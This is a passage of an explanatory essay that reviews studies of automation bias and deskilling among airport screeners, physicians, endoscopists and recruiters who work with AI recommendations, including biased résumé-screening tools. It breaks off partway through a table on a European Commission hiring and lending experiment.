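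The software can also miss the threat and mark something harmless in the same bag, which researchers call a miscue. The screener examines the marked object, finds nothing wrong and may stop searching. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (2025) investigated this with airport security screeners, and CASRA (2025) reports that miscues can reduce detection. Screeners therefore need to learn to check the rest of the bag after clearing an alarm. ECAC's training experts have considered research on the side effects of such errors (*News Point*, 2026). CASRA has also used eye-tracking to study how APIDS change where screeners look, and was still analysing the data in June 2025 (*Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis*, 2025).

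Some airports may go further and show screeners only the bags that the software has flagged. A manufacturer's representative describes this "alarm-only viewing" in a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*. In the example above, screeners would inspect about 509 images instead of 10,000, which should leave more time for each bag. Prohibited items would be about 18 times as common among those images, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. But nobody would see the tenth item, which the software missed. The added risk depends on how often screeners would have found that item, which is probably less often if they have come to rely on the software.

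TIP will have to change as well. A screener's response to a planted gun mainly shows whether they accept a correct alarm if the software has marked the gun, and whether they still search for themselves if it hasn't. A single hit rate would mix these two skills. If screeners saw images only after an alarm, they would never see an item planted in an unflagged bag. ECAC's technical experts planned in 2026 to write a concept paper on TIP for APIDS and for this alarm-only viewing.

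## Doctors trained in AI who followed wrong advice

Airport screeners train on the kinds of items they have to find. Many courses for people who work with AI teach the broader subject of AI literacy, and EU law also calls for companies to develop this literacy in their staff. A trial in Pakistan tested how doctors with this kind of training performed when the AI was wrong.

### The trial in Pakistan

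*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models such as ChatGPT can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o.

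The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group the answers came from, then scored them on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against those diagnoses, and the next steps proposed.

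The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the whole gap comes from the flawed cases and would be about 28 points there. By the same reasoning, about 62% of first choices on the flawed cases were correct. So the physicians did not follow the AI blindly, but its errors still made them much less accurate despite their 20 hours of training.

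Half the cases in the flawed group contained an error, which is probably far more than a doctor would see in practice. If errors had been rarer, the doctors might have missed more of them, as people searching X-ray images do.

### Misled, or merely left without help?

The trial cannot show what the course achieved, because everyone had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or 30.

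An earlier trial of 60 doctors, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation. Its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), describes a comparison between trained doctors with access to ChatGPT-4o and trained doctors without it. A talk summary from KAUST, a Saudi university, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), attributes a gain of 27.5 points to "a structured AI literacy intervention". But both groups had the training, so the gain measures how much ChatGPT helped trained doctors rather than the effect of the training.

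That figure also makes the later result harder to interpret, because some of the gap may come from doctors who were not misled. A doctor who spots an error and ignores the advice still lacks the good advice that the other group received. If the earlier gain carried over, that lack could by itself lower scores by around 27 points per case, and the estimated gap on the flawed cases was about 28. These numbers give only a rough indication, because the two trials' scores are not directly comparable.

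A third group that worked without AI would have separated errors caused by believing the wrong advice from errors made despite rejecting it. Doctors who make the first kind of error need to get better at checking advice, while those who make the second need more medical training.

### Trained and untrained people compared

Most experiments that compare trained with untrained people involve school students. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a short general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles with help from ChatGPT, which gave wrong advice on four of them.

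The students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%, and that difference was statistically significant. Their reluctance to object, measured by the signal detection statistic c, was lower, at about 0.15 compared with 0.5 for the untrained students. Their d′, which measures the ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones, was about 0.4, compared with 0.7. With so few students, the lower d′ may be chance, but nothing suggests that the text improved this ability.

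Reading about AI may also make people more confident in themselves. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people solved problems with AI and then judged how well they had done. Those with higher AI literacy judged themselves less accurately, though this correlation does not prove that literacy was the cause.

Practice seems to work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop where they looked for problems in a language model's answers, predicted whether a prompt would work, and revised it when it didn't. Two days later they solved science problems with an AI. The researchers supplied a suggested prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out important information.

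The trained pupils accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% among pupils who had not attended the workshop. When a poor prompt produced an answer, the trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the AI's answers more accurately and accepted nearly as many of the good prompts, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. However, the school assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The two groups may have differed from the start.

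Some evidence also supports training people on specific failures. The intelligence analysts who studied the typical flaws of AI-generated pictures became better at telling them from real photographs. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced reliance on its wrong answers. But they also cite a five-minute general text that reduced both kinds of mistake, so specificity cannot fully explain these improvements.

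None of these experiments tested doctors. For medicine, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice, like the planted errors in the Pakistani trial. The proposal is sensible because doctors would practise disagreeing with the AI, but it still needs a randomised comparison with an ordinary course.

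### Checks built into the work

The same review recommends that clinicians assess the patient themselves before they see the AI's opinion. This gives them a judgment to compare the advice with, but the advice still influences them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants' AI-aided estimates moved systematically from their independent estimates towards the AI's, which they gave nearly as much weight as their own. It is reasonable to give weight to a second opinion that is usually good, but a bad one will then also pull the answer towards it.

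Other designs have users stop and reflect, and how well this works depends on the wording of the prompt. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such prompts in AI-assisted writing. People missed the fewest errors when they had to consider the assumptions behind the AI's plan, and the most when they had to answer "what if" questions.

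Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a different aid in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic-light signal for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

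This trial is the strongest evidence that information on the screen can reduce the harm from giving trained doctors wrong advice. It does not show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light reduced the harm. The researchers had also inserted the errors themselves, which probably made them easier for other models to recognise. Several models may share a mistake that arises naturally, and the light would then be green. A doctor who looks closely only at red cases is partly relying on a second machine to do the checking.

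An AI can also withhold advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it limited the harm from wrong advice overall, but that clinicians then missed more conditions. Some of them may have taken the lack of advice as a sign that no condition was present.

### Experience as protection

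Medical skill itself offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82% to 46%. The two groups were almost equally accurate otherwise, so a test without AI would hardly have shown which radiologists were more likely to resist a bad suggestion.

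In a smaller experiment, experience gave stronger protection against wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for weak, bulging arteries. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 63% as normal without the AI's marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal with or without the marks.

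*Stuck on Suggestions* warns that experienced professionals may also ignore good advice. People who stay in a speciality for decades may differ from beginners in more than practice. Still, the effect of experience is large enough that it would be worrying if AI reduces the skill of the people who use it.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

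Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The examination date determined whether the AI was on or off, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

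In the three months before they began using AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI (22.4%). This is a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI was on, as if waiting for it to point something out.

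The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never had the AI. Other things also changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have rushed their searches, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

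The later patients were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which has the opposite effect. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop. Rates fell the most at two centres where they had initially been high, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, arguably the more important figure, did not change.

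The 25.3% detection rate in examinations with AI is also puzzling, because it was lower than the rate before the AI was introduced, yet such systems raised detection by about 8 points in randomised trials. The doctors' own searching may have declined so much that the AI could not make up for it, or something unrelated to AI, such as haste or a different mix of patients, may have lowered detection in every examination.

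### Attempts to find the effect again

Two later studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, because this measure does not require laboratory results.

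| Group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two countries' rates measure different things, so only the changes within each row are informative. The less experienced Norwegians found more polyps with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after it was removed. Some of the less experienced doctors performed only two dozen or so examinations or fewer in the last phase, and they also had up to two years to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss of skill.

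Pedersen and colleagues point out that their study differs from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were switching between AI and unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI. Deskilling could therefore be a temporary habit that ends when doctors stop using AI. That would ease concerns about lasting harm, but most hospitals that have bought an AI intend to keep using it.

In the other study, from Japan, Okumura and colleagues compared more than 4,700 examinations over three years at a centre that used AI in some of them, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The research team included developers of the AI system, and here too three years of practice could mask a loss of skill.

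Budzyń and colleagues described their work as a way to generate hypotheses in their reply to letters about it. That description is fair, because one study found a drop with several possible causes and two found no drop. Deskilling in colonoscopy remains plausible but unproven.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives a much older and more general reason to expect deskilling. Designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the process and take over when the automation fails. Taking over requires manual skill and a working knowledge of the process, and both fade without use. An operator who was once an expert may therefore be out of practice when they need to take over.

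When an operator has to take over, the task is likely to be difficult because something has already gone wrong. It takes more skill than usual, and the operator has had little recent practice. Better automation makes this worse because it fails less often, which gives the operator fewer chances to act. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

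She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant learned their skills by running it by hand, and that their successors will not have had that chance. The Polish endoscopists had learned to find adenomas long before AI could do it. A trainee who has always had the AI's marks on the screen may never acquire the skill to check them, which the law expects an overseer to have.

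Colonoscopy only partly fits the argument, because the endoscopist still guides the camera and watches the screen in every examination, and the AI takes over only some of the searching. This may be one reason the Norwegian and Japanese studies found no decline. The argument applies more strongly where the AI drafts the entire diagnosis and the doctor only approves it.

### Practice without the machine

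The obvious remedy is for doctors to work regularly without AI. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods with the system switched off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without it. Separate audits are useful because a combined figure would hide a decline in doctors' unaided performance for as long as the AI kept working.

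Unaided work may not be enough to prevent deskilling. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction. If the drop was real deskilling, this amount of practice did not prevent it.

Practising without AI may also lead doctors to miss adenomas. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, about eight in every 100 patients examined without it have an adenoma that the doctor would have found with it. In routine use the benefit is often smaller or absent. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they could practise without it at little risk to patients. The less experienced doctors gained nearly 8 points, so their patients would face the greatest risk of a missed adenoma, even though these doctors most need to build up their skill.

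Simulation avoids this problem, and an instructor can include errors whose right answers are known. But it takes doctors away from patients, and someone has to prepare the cases and update them as the AI changes. Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen failure. Unaided work on real patients at least exposes doctors to cases that nobody selected in advance.

### Skills that may not be worth keeping

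Van de Sande and colleagues object to the word "deskilling" and prefer "skill reallocation", by which they mean that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other things. An endoscopist who spends less effort scanning each frame might take more care to expose the whole surface of the bowel or to decide which growths matter. They compare this with what happened after calculators and autopilots arrived, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

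Some evidence even suggests that the human check may not be worth having. Medical Economics reports research in which people who double-checked an AI that outperformed them made the results worse than the AI's alone. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did no better than medical AI alone. If human checking makes results worse on a particular task, a hospital that spends money to maintain its doctors' unaided skill may be paying for worse care.

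An overseer's job is to catch the cases the AI gets wrong, and an average of this kind does not measure how well they do that. A doctor who is worse than the AI overall can still be useful if they make mistakes on different patients and know when to disagree with it. A hospital can test this by planting errors in the AI's advice, then counting how many its doctors correct and how many right answers they change to wrong ones. If the wrong changes would harm patients more than the corrections would help them, there is little reason to preserve the skill for everyday checking, although a few specialists may still need it for when the system is down. The hospital would then also have to stop relying on a doctor's signature as a safeguard.

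## Résumé screeners working with a biased AI

A recruiter who follows a biased AI can pick a well-qualified person every time and still turn away equally good applicants of another race or sex. Because no single choice looks like a mistake, this bias can be harder to detect than a doctor's wrong diagnosis, which later tests may reveal. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily people adopt such a bias when an AI helps them screen résumés.

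### Choosing among equally good applicants

The researchers recruited 528 people in the United States through an online platform. The experiment covered 16 occupations, half of them well-paid, high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner and half low-paid jobs such as housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview.

Two applicants were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student association, signalled their race. The researchers chose work histories that other people had rated as similar in quality. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that selected him. Each remaining decision therefore selected two applicants of one race and one of the other.

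Participants screened applicants for the first job without AI. For the next three jobs, they saw recommendations from a neutral, a moderately biased and a severely biased AI, in random order. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. The severely biased version recommended both applicants from one racial group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models favoured white applicants for the same jobs, then used those rates or reversed them.

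The analysis covered 1,526 decisions. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more white applicants than non-white ones.

| AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against white applicants | 25% | 23% |
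| Severe bias against white applicants | 9% | 14% |

Participants' choices were about even when they had no AI or when its advice was neutral. When the bias was moderate, they favoured white applicants at almost the same rate as the AI did. They departed noticeably from the AI's rate only when the bias was severe, and then by just 9 to 15 percentage points.

The AI's advice was easy to follow because the four qualified applicants were about equally good, so participants could use it to choose among them without picking a worse applicant. The results show how an AI's bias can affect who is selected when applicants are close in quality, as they often are near the cut-off for an interview. They do not show that people would choose a clearly worse applicant on an AI's recommendation.

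Moderate bias was also nearly impossible to detect, because each participant saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations. Even a very alert screener would have needed aggregate monitoring to notice it.

### Who resisted the advice

Wilson and colleagues found that hiring experience, familiarity with the use of AI in hiring, stated beliefs about race and measured implicit bias did not significantly improve predictions of people's choices. The analysis was exploratory and measured experience with a single three-option question, so it cannot show that professional recruiters would do no better. Still, employers should not assume that hiring experience will make a manager resist a biased AI.

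Rating the AI's advice as poor did little to protect participants from its bias. Among those who did so, severe bias against white applicants still reduced how likely they were to select mostly white applicants for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. This figure is very uncertain because only 8% of participants, about 42 people, gave that rating, which leaves roughly ten for each combination of job status and direction of bias.

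Among participants who said the AI's advice had not mattered, severe bias that matched common stereotypes changed their choices by only 4 points on average, while severe bias that contradicted those stereotypes changed their choices by 49 points. These participants may have recognised the familiar kind of discrimination but missed the unfamiliar kind. If so, training that covers only well-known stereotypes would leave recruiters unprepared for an AI that is biased in an unexpected way.

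People can miss even a familiar bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, showed German-speaking participants an algorithm that scored Turkish applicants 10 points below equally qualified German ones. About 60% of those who saw the biased scores did not notice the bias, even when asked about it directly. People who changed more scores were more likely to notice. Checking scores may help people notice a bias, or noticing it may prompt them to make changes.

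### The implicit association test

Wilson and colleagues also gave every participant an implicit association test, which took about five minutes. Some employers use these tests in training on unconscious bias. People use two keys to sort words and faces (or surnames, in some versions) as fast as they can. In one round, white faces share a key with words such as "competent", and non-white faces share the other key with words such as "incompetent". Another round reverses the pairing. Being faster in the first round is scored as an unconscious association between white people and high status.

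The researchers randomly assigned participants to take the test either before or after screening résumés. Those who screened first tended to favour white applicants more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Among those who took the test first, this difference shrank or reversed. They chose Black and Hispanic applicants about 13% more often for high-status jobs, and Asian applicants about 13% less often for low-status jobs.

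The University of Washington reported in its press release that bias "dropped 13%", a stronger claim than the data support. The interaction between job status and test order was statistically significant (p = 0.006), so the gap between high-status and low-status jobs probably depended on the order. But no comparison between two particular groups was significant. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that stereotyped choices changed overall, but weak evidence about which choices changed or by how much.

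There is also no good evidence that the test helped people resist the AI. The effect of test order on stereotyped choices did not detectably depend on what the AI recommended (p = 0.62). Taking the test may have made people more willing to choose applicants who did not fit a stereotype, whatever the AI recommended, rather than better at recognising biased recommendations.

The instructions presented the exercise as a test of speed and accuracy rather than a lesson about bias, so the result is weak evidence about longer courses. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, but the exercise is short enough to be worth testing on recruiters before they screen résumés.

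### Human resources staff and wrong advice

In an earlier study, *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) tested 1,403 people in five experiments, including one with 242 human resources employees. Participants screened applicants for head of quality management at a car-industry company. They first practised on two résumés and learned whether their answers were right, then compared 16 two-page résumés with a list of selection criteria.

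Half of the applicants met the criteria and half did not, so every decision had a right answer, which is unusual in hiring. Some participants received advice from either an AI or a named colleague, and 75% of it was correct. The source of the advice made no significant difference to how accurately the human resources staff judged the résumés.

Without advice, these staff were right about 68% of the résumés. Correct advice raised this to 71%, and wrong advice lowered it to 56%. On average, staff who received advice did no better than those who did not, and they would have scored 75% by following it every time.

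The staff rejected 56% of the wrong advice and 29% of the correct advice. In signal detection theory, this gives a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of about 0.2. Even with written criteria and brief practice, they were poor at telling wrong advice from right and leaned slightly towards accepting advice.

The later experiments tested whether explanations would help students reject wrong advice. Heat maps highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's advice, and in another version bar charts showed the AI's estimate of how well an applicant met each criterion. Neither significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice. Giving people unlimited time with the heat maps did not help either. With the bar charts, people who received wrong advice became more confident in their decisions but no more accurate.

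### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Human review had a better effect in a study of recruiters' everyday work. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed data from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has offered them a list of 100 candidates before they search. They can choose from the list and then search for more people, or skip it and rely on their own searches.

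The data cover 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025, for which recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times. To measure gender balance, Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women selected by the share of available men selected. A ratio of 1 means women and men had the same chance of being selected. If recruiters contacted 10 of every 1,000 available men and 8 of every 1,000 available women, the ratio would be 0.8.

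| How candidates were chosen | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| AI's highest-ranked candidates, without human review | 0.699 |
| Recruiters' choices from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters' own searches after skipping the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters' choices from the list and their later searches combined | 0.854 |

The first figure includes vacancies for which recruiters skipped the AI's list. Where they used the list, the AI's highest-ranked candidates had a ratio of 0.710, and human review raised it by about 0.08. This is the clearest evidence that the recruiters corrected some of the AI's imbalance, because the ratios before and after review come from the same vacancies.

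The advantage of combining the list with later searches is less certain because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry or how difficult the vacancy seemed. They may have used it more for vacancies where a balanced selection was easier to achieve.

The ratio also compares the selected candidates with everyone available in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the job. If few women in the database are electricians, even a fair search for electricians will produce a low ratio. The study therefore shows that human review made the selections more balanced, but not that each decision was fairer. Jobindex did not know whom the employers hired.

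### Why the findings may differ

The Danish recruiters had more reason to depart from the AI than the American participants did. They looked at an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and contacted 23 people, so they could compare candidates who differed in experience and skills. The American participants chose among applicants whom the researchers had made equal, so a careful reading of the résumés gave them little reason to overrule the AI.

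The recruiters were also freer to ignore the AI. They skipped its list for 37% of vacancies, and when they used it they could still search for other people. Kaya and Bogers found that the ratio was higher among the candidates recruiters contacted than among those they viewed, and suggest that closer scrutiny led to fairer choices. In the American experiment, the time limit left about a minute for each qualified résumé.

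Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender from recruiters, while the American résumés made race obvious. Hiding gender cannot by itself remove an AI's bias, because a recruiter who accepted the AI's whole list would also accept its gender imbalance. But it makes recruiters rely on other information, which may give them a reason to reject the AI's ranking.

Another possible explanation is that recruiters learned to work with the AI. For vacancies where they used its list, the gender balance of their choices improved over the 27 months. But the AI's lists for those vacancies also became more balanced, although Jobindex never retrained the system. A change in the people registered in the database could explain both trends.

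Professional experience alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the human resources staff in the experiments by Cecil and colleagues handled wrong advice no better than students did. The studies also concern different countries and kinds of discrimination, and a recruiter who corrects an imbalance between men and women might not correct one between racial groups.

The findings are also less contradictory than they first appear. Choices from the AI's list were slightly less balanced than those of Danish recruiters who skipped it, which may mean the AI had some influence. But in a European Commission experiment, professionals often ignored the AI's advice. In the German experiment in *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management*, participants became less likely to select a foreign applicant when the AI recommended one, perhaps because of algorithm aversion. Rejecting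 an AI's advice can also lead to less equal outcomes.

### Judging applicants against written criteria

A recruiter needs their own standard to disagree with an AI for good reasons. Employers can provide one by writing specific criteria before anyone sees the AI's scores. A recruiter can check for "three years of managing a production team", while "leadership potential" leaves much more room for the AI's score to influence their judgment.

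Applying criteria accurately is a skill in itself. In the experiments by Cecil and colleagues, human resources staff who received no advice misjudged almost a third of the résumés, even with the criteria in front of them. In the American experiment, participants chose the unqualified applicant in 15% of the original decisions, even though the AI never recommended him. Some of them were probably careless, but a recruiter who makes such mistakes cannot be relied on to catch the AI's mistakes.

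Employers can train and test this skill with résumés whose right answers they know, including some with planted errors in the AI's advice.

When applicants meet the criteria equally well, an AI recommendation is a tempting tie-breaker, and this is how bias affected decisions in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Recruiters need another way to break ties, such as interviewing all the tied applicants, comparing work samples or drawing lots.

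### Forming a view before seeing the advice

Without AI, the American participants chose about evenly between white and non-white applicants. Their judgment was less biased than the AI recommendations that later changed it. This is a reason for recruiters to assess an applicant and write down their reasoning before they see the AI's score.

As in the pathology experiment, the AI's advice may still sway recruiters who have already formed a view, so they must also be able to say what new fact justifies a change of mind. For example, a recruiter could change their mind about a candidate after noticing that she lacks the required licence, but not because the AI gave her a low score.

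Employers can also analyse recruiters' written first judgments. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends comparing AI-assisted decisions with those of people who have not seen the AI's output, and checking whether reviewers defer to it more for some groups. Suppose recruiters initially favour 100 men and 100 women whom the AI then rejects. If they change their minds about 10 of the men and 30 of the women, they are deferring to the AI more often when the candidate is a woman, even if each change looks reasonable.

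Judging candidates before seeing the AI's list takes time, and employers often buy these systems to avoid reading every application. They could require an independent first judgment for only a random sample, which would keep recruiters in practice and still reveal unequal deference to the AI. No study has yet shown that judging first is best, and the Danish recruiters got their most balanced results when they saw the AI's list first.

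### Recognising proxies for race and sex

An AI can discriminate without knowing an applicant's race or sex if it uses a proxy, a feature that correlates with one of them. Attending a women's college is an obvious proxy for sex. Career breaks, part-time work and postcodes can also be proxies, and some of these may look relevant to the job.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested how well people recognise proxies. They asked 350 people to predict, with help from an AI biased against women, whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. Some participants saw the borrower's gender, while others saw the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Some also saw how much each feature had contributed to the AI's prediction.

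These explanations helped people notice the bias when the AI used gender directly, but not when it used the university. In both cases they led people to make fewer favourable predictions for women. A list of reasons may have made the AI's predictions seem more justified.

Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the AI was biased and, in some groups, which universities had mostly female students. People who received both facts without explanations of individual predictions were more likely to call the AI unfair, but their decisions became no fairer. When people also had the explanations, both their awareness and their decisions improved. They seem to have needed both to know that a feature was a proxy and to see where the AI had used it.

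Training for recruiters should therefore cover the proxies in their own system and applicant pool, give them practice with real explanations, and teach them to ask whether a feature matters for the job. A gap in employment may be relevant if a licence has lapsed, but it is often a poor predictor of how well someone will work. Recruiters will still miss proxies made up of several harmless-looking features. A technician with data on many applicants has a better chance of finding these.

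### Knowing discrimination law

A recruiter who finds a suspicious pattern needs to know whether it could be unlawful and what they are allowed to do about it. American law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, and disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a group without adequate justification. EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. A recruiter who looks only for hostile intent will miss most of the discrimination a biased AI can cause.

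Under an American rule of thumb, there may be evidence of disparate impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. An employer that interviews 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.7 and should investigate. If it interviews three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is lower, at 0.67, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. Kaya and Bogers caution that the 80% rule may not be appropriate in the EU.

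A recruiter who notices that an AI favours white applicants might try to compensate by choosing people because they are not white, but this could itself be unlawful disparate treatment. It is usually safer to reassess all the applicants against the job criteria without the AI's scores, and to report the pattern to someone who can investigate the system and stop its use.

Recruiters also need to keep up with changes in the rules and their enforcement. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) reported in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had halted its investigations of disparate impact claims. They also noted that a new Texas law on AI holds companies liable only if they intended to discriminate. A company that hires in several places may therefore need to train its recruiters to a stricter standard than some local regulators enforce.

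## Recruiters and bank staff in a European Commission experiment

A recruiter who recognises a biased recommendation and knows that following it could be unlawful must still be willing to reject it. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested this with human resources and banking professionals, telling them when an AI took gender and nationality into account. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2025) reports that participants followed this AI as often as one they knew ignored both characteristics, though they hardly followed either.

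### Real applicants and real payments

In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. For the hiring scenario, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. For the lending scenario, they decided how much they would repay, if anything, from a loan of 100 points that grew to 300. On average, they completed 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

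The researchers used these results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, which came from a short questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

The AI was called "fair" only because it lacked information about two protected characteristics. The researchers had first tried to correct the training data, but could not protect both characteristics at once. The models could still use proxies for gender, such as income, and experts at a later workshop questioned whether leaving out protected characteristics guarantees fairness.

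Between June and August 2023, 1,411 professionals, half from human resources and half from banking, each chose between two applicants 12 times. A third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Human resources staff earned four points for every sum the applicant had solved correctly, minus a wage of 100 points, and bank staff earned whatever the borrower had repaid. A hundred points were worth €4.30.

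Before choosing, participants said which characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they preferred. They then saw a summary of their preferences and, if they had an AI, a summary of how it weighed the same characteristics. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and assured users of the fair AI that relying on it would not. For each applicant, the AI displayed a grade for every characteristic and an overall grade.

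### Choices no better than chance

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest difference in most pairs, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. The table compares the average performance of the applicants they chose with that of the applicants the AI recommended.

| | Hiring: correct sums | Lending: points repaid |
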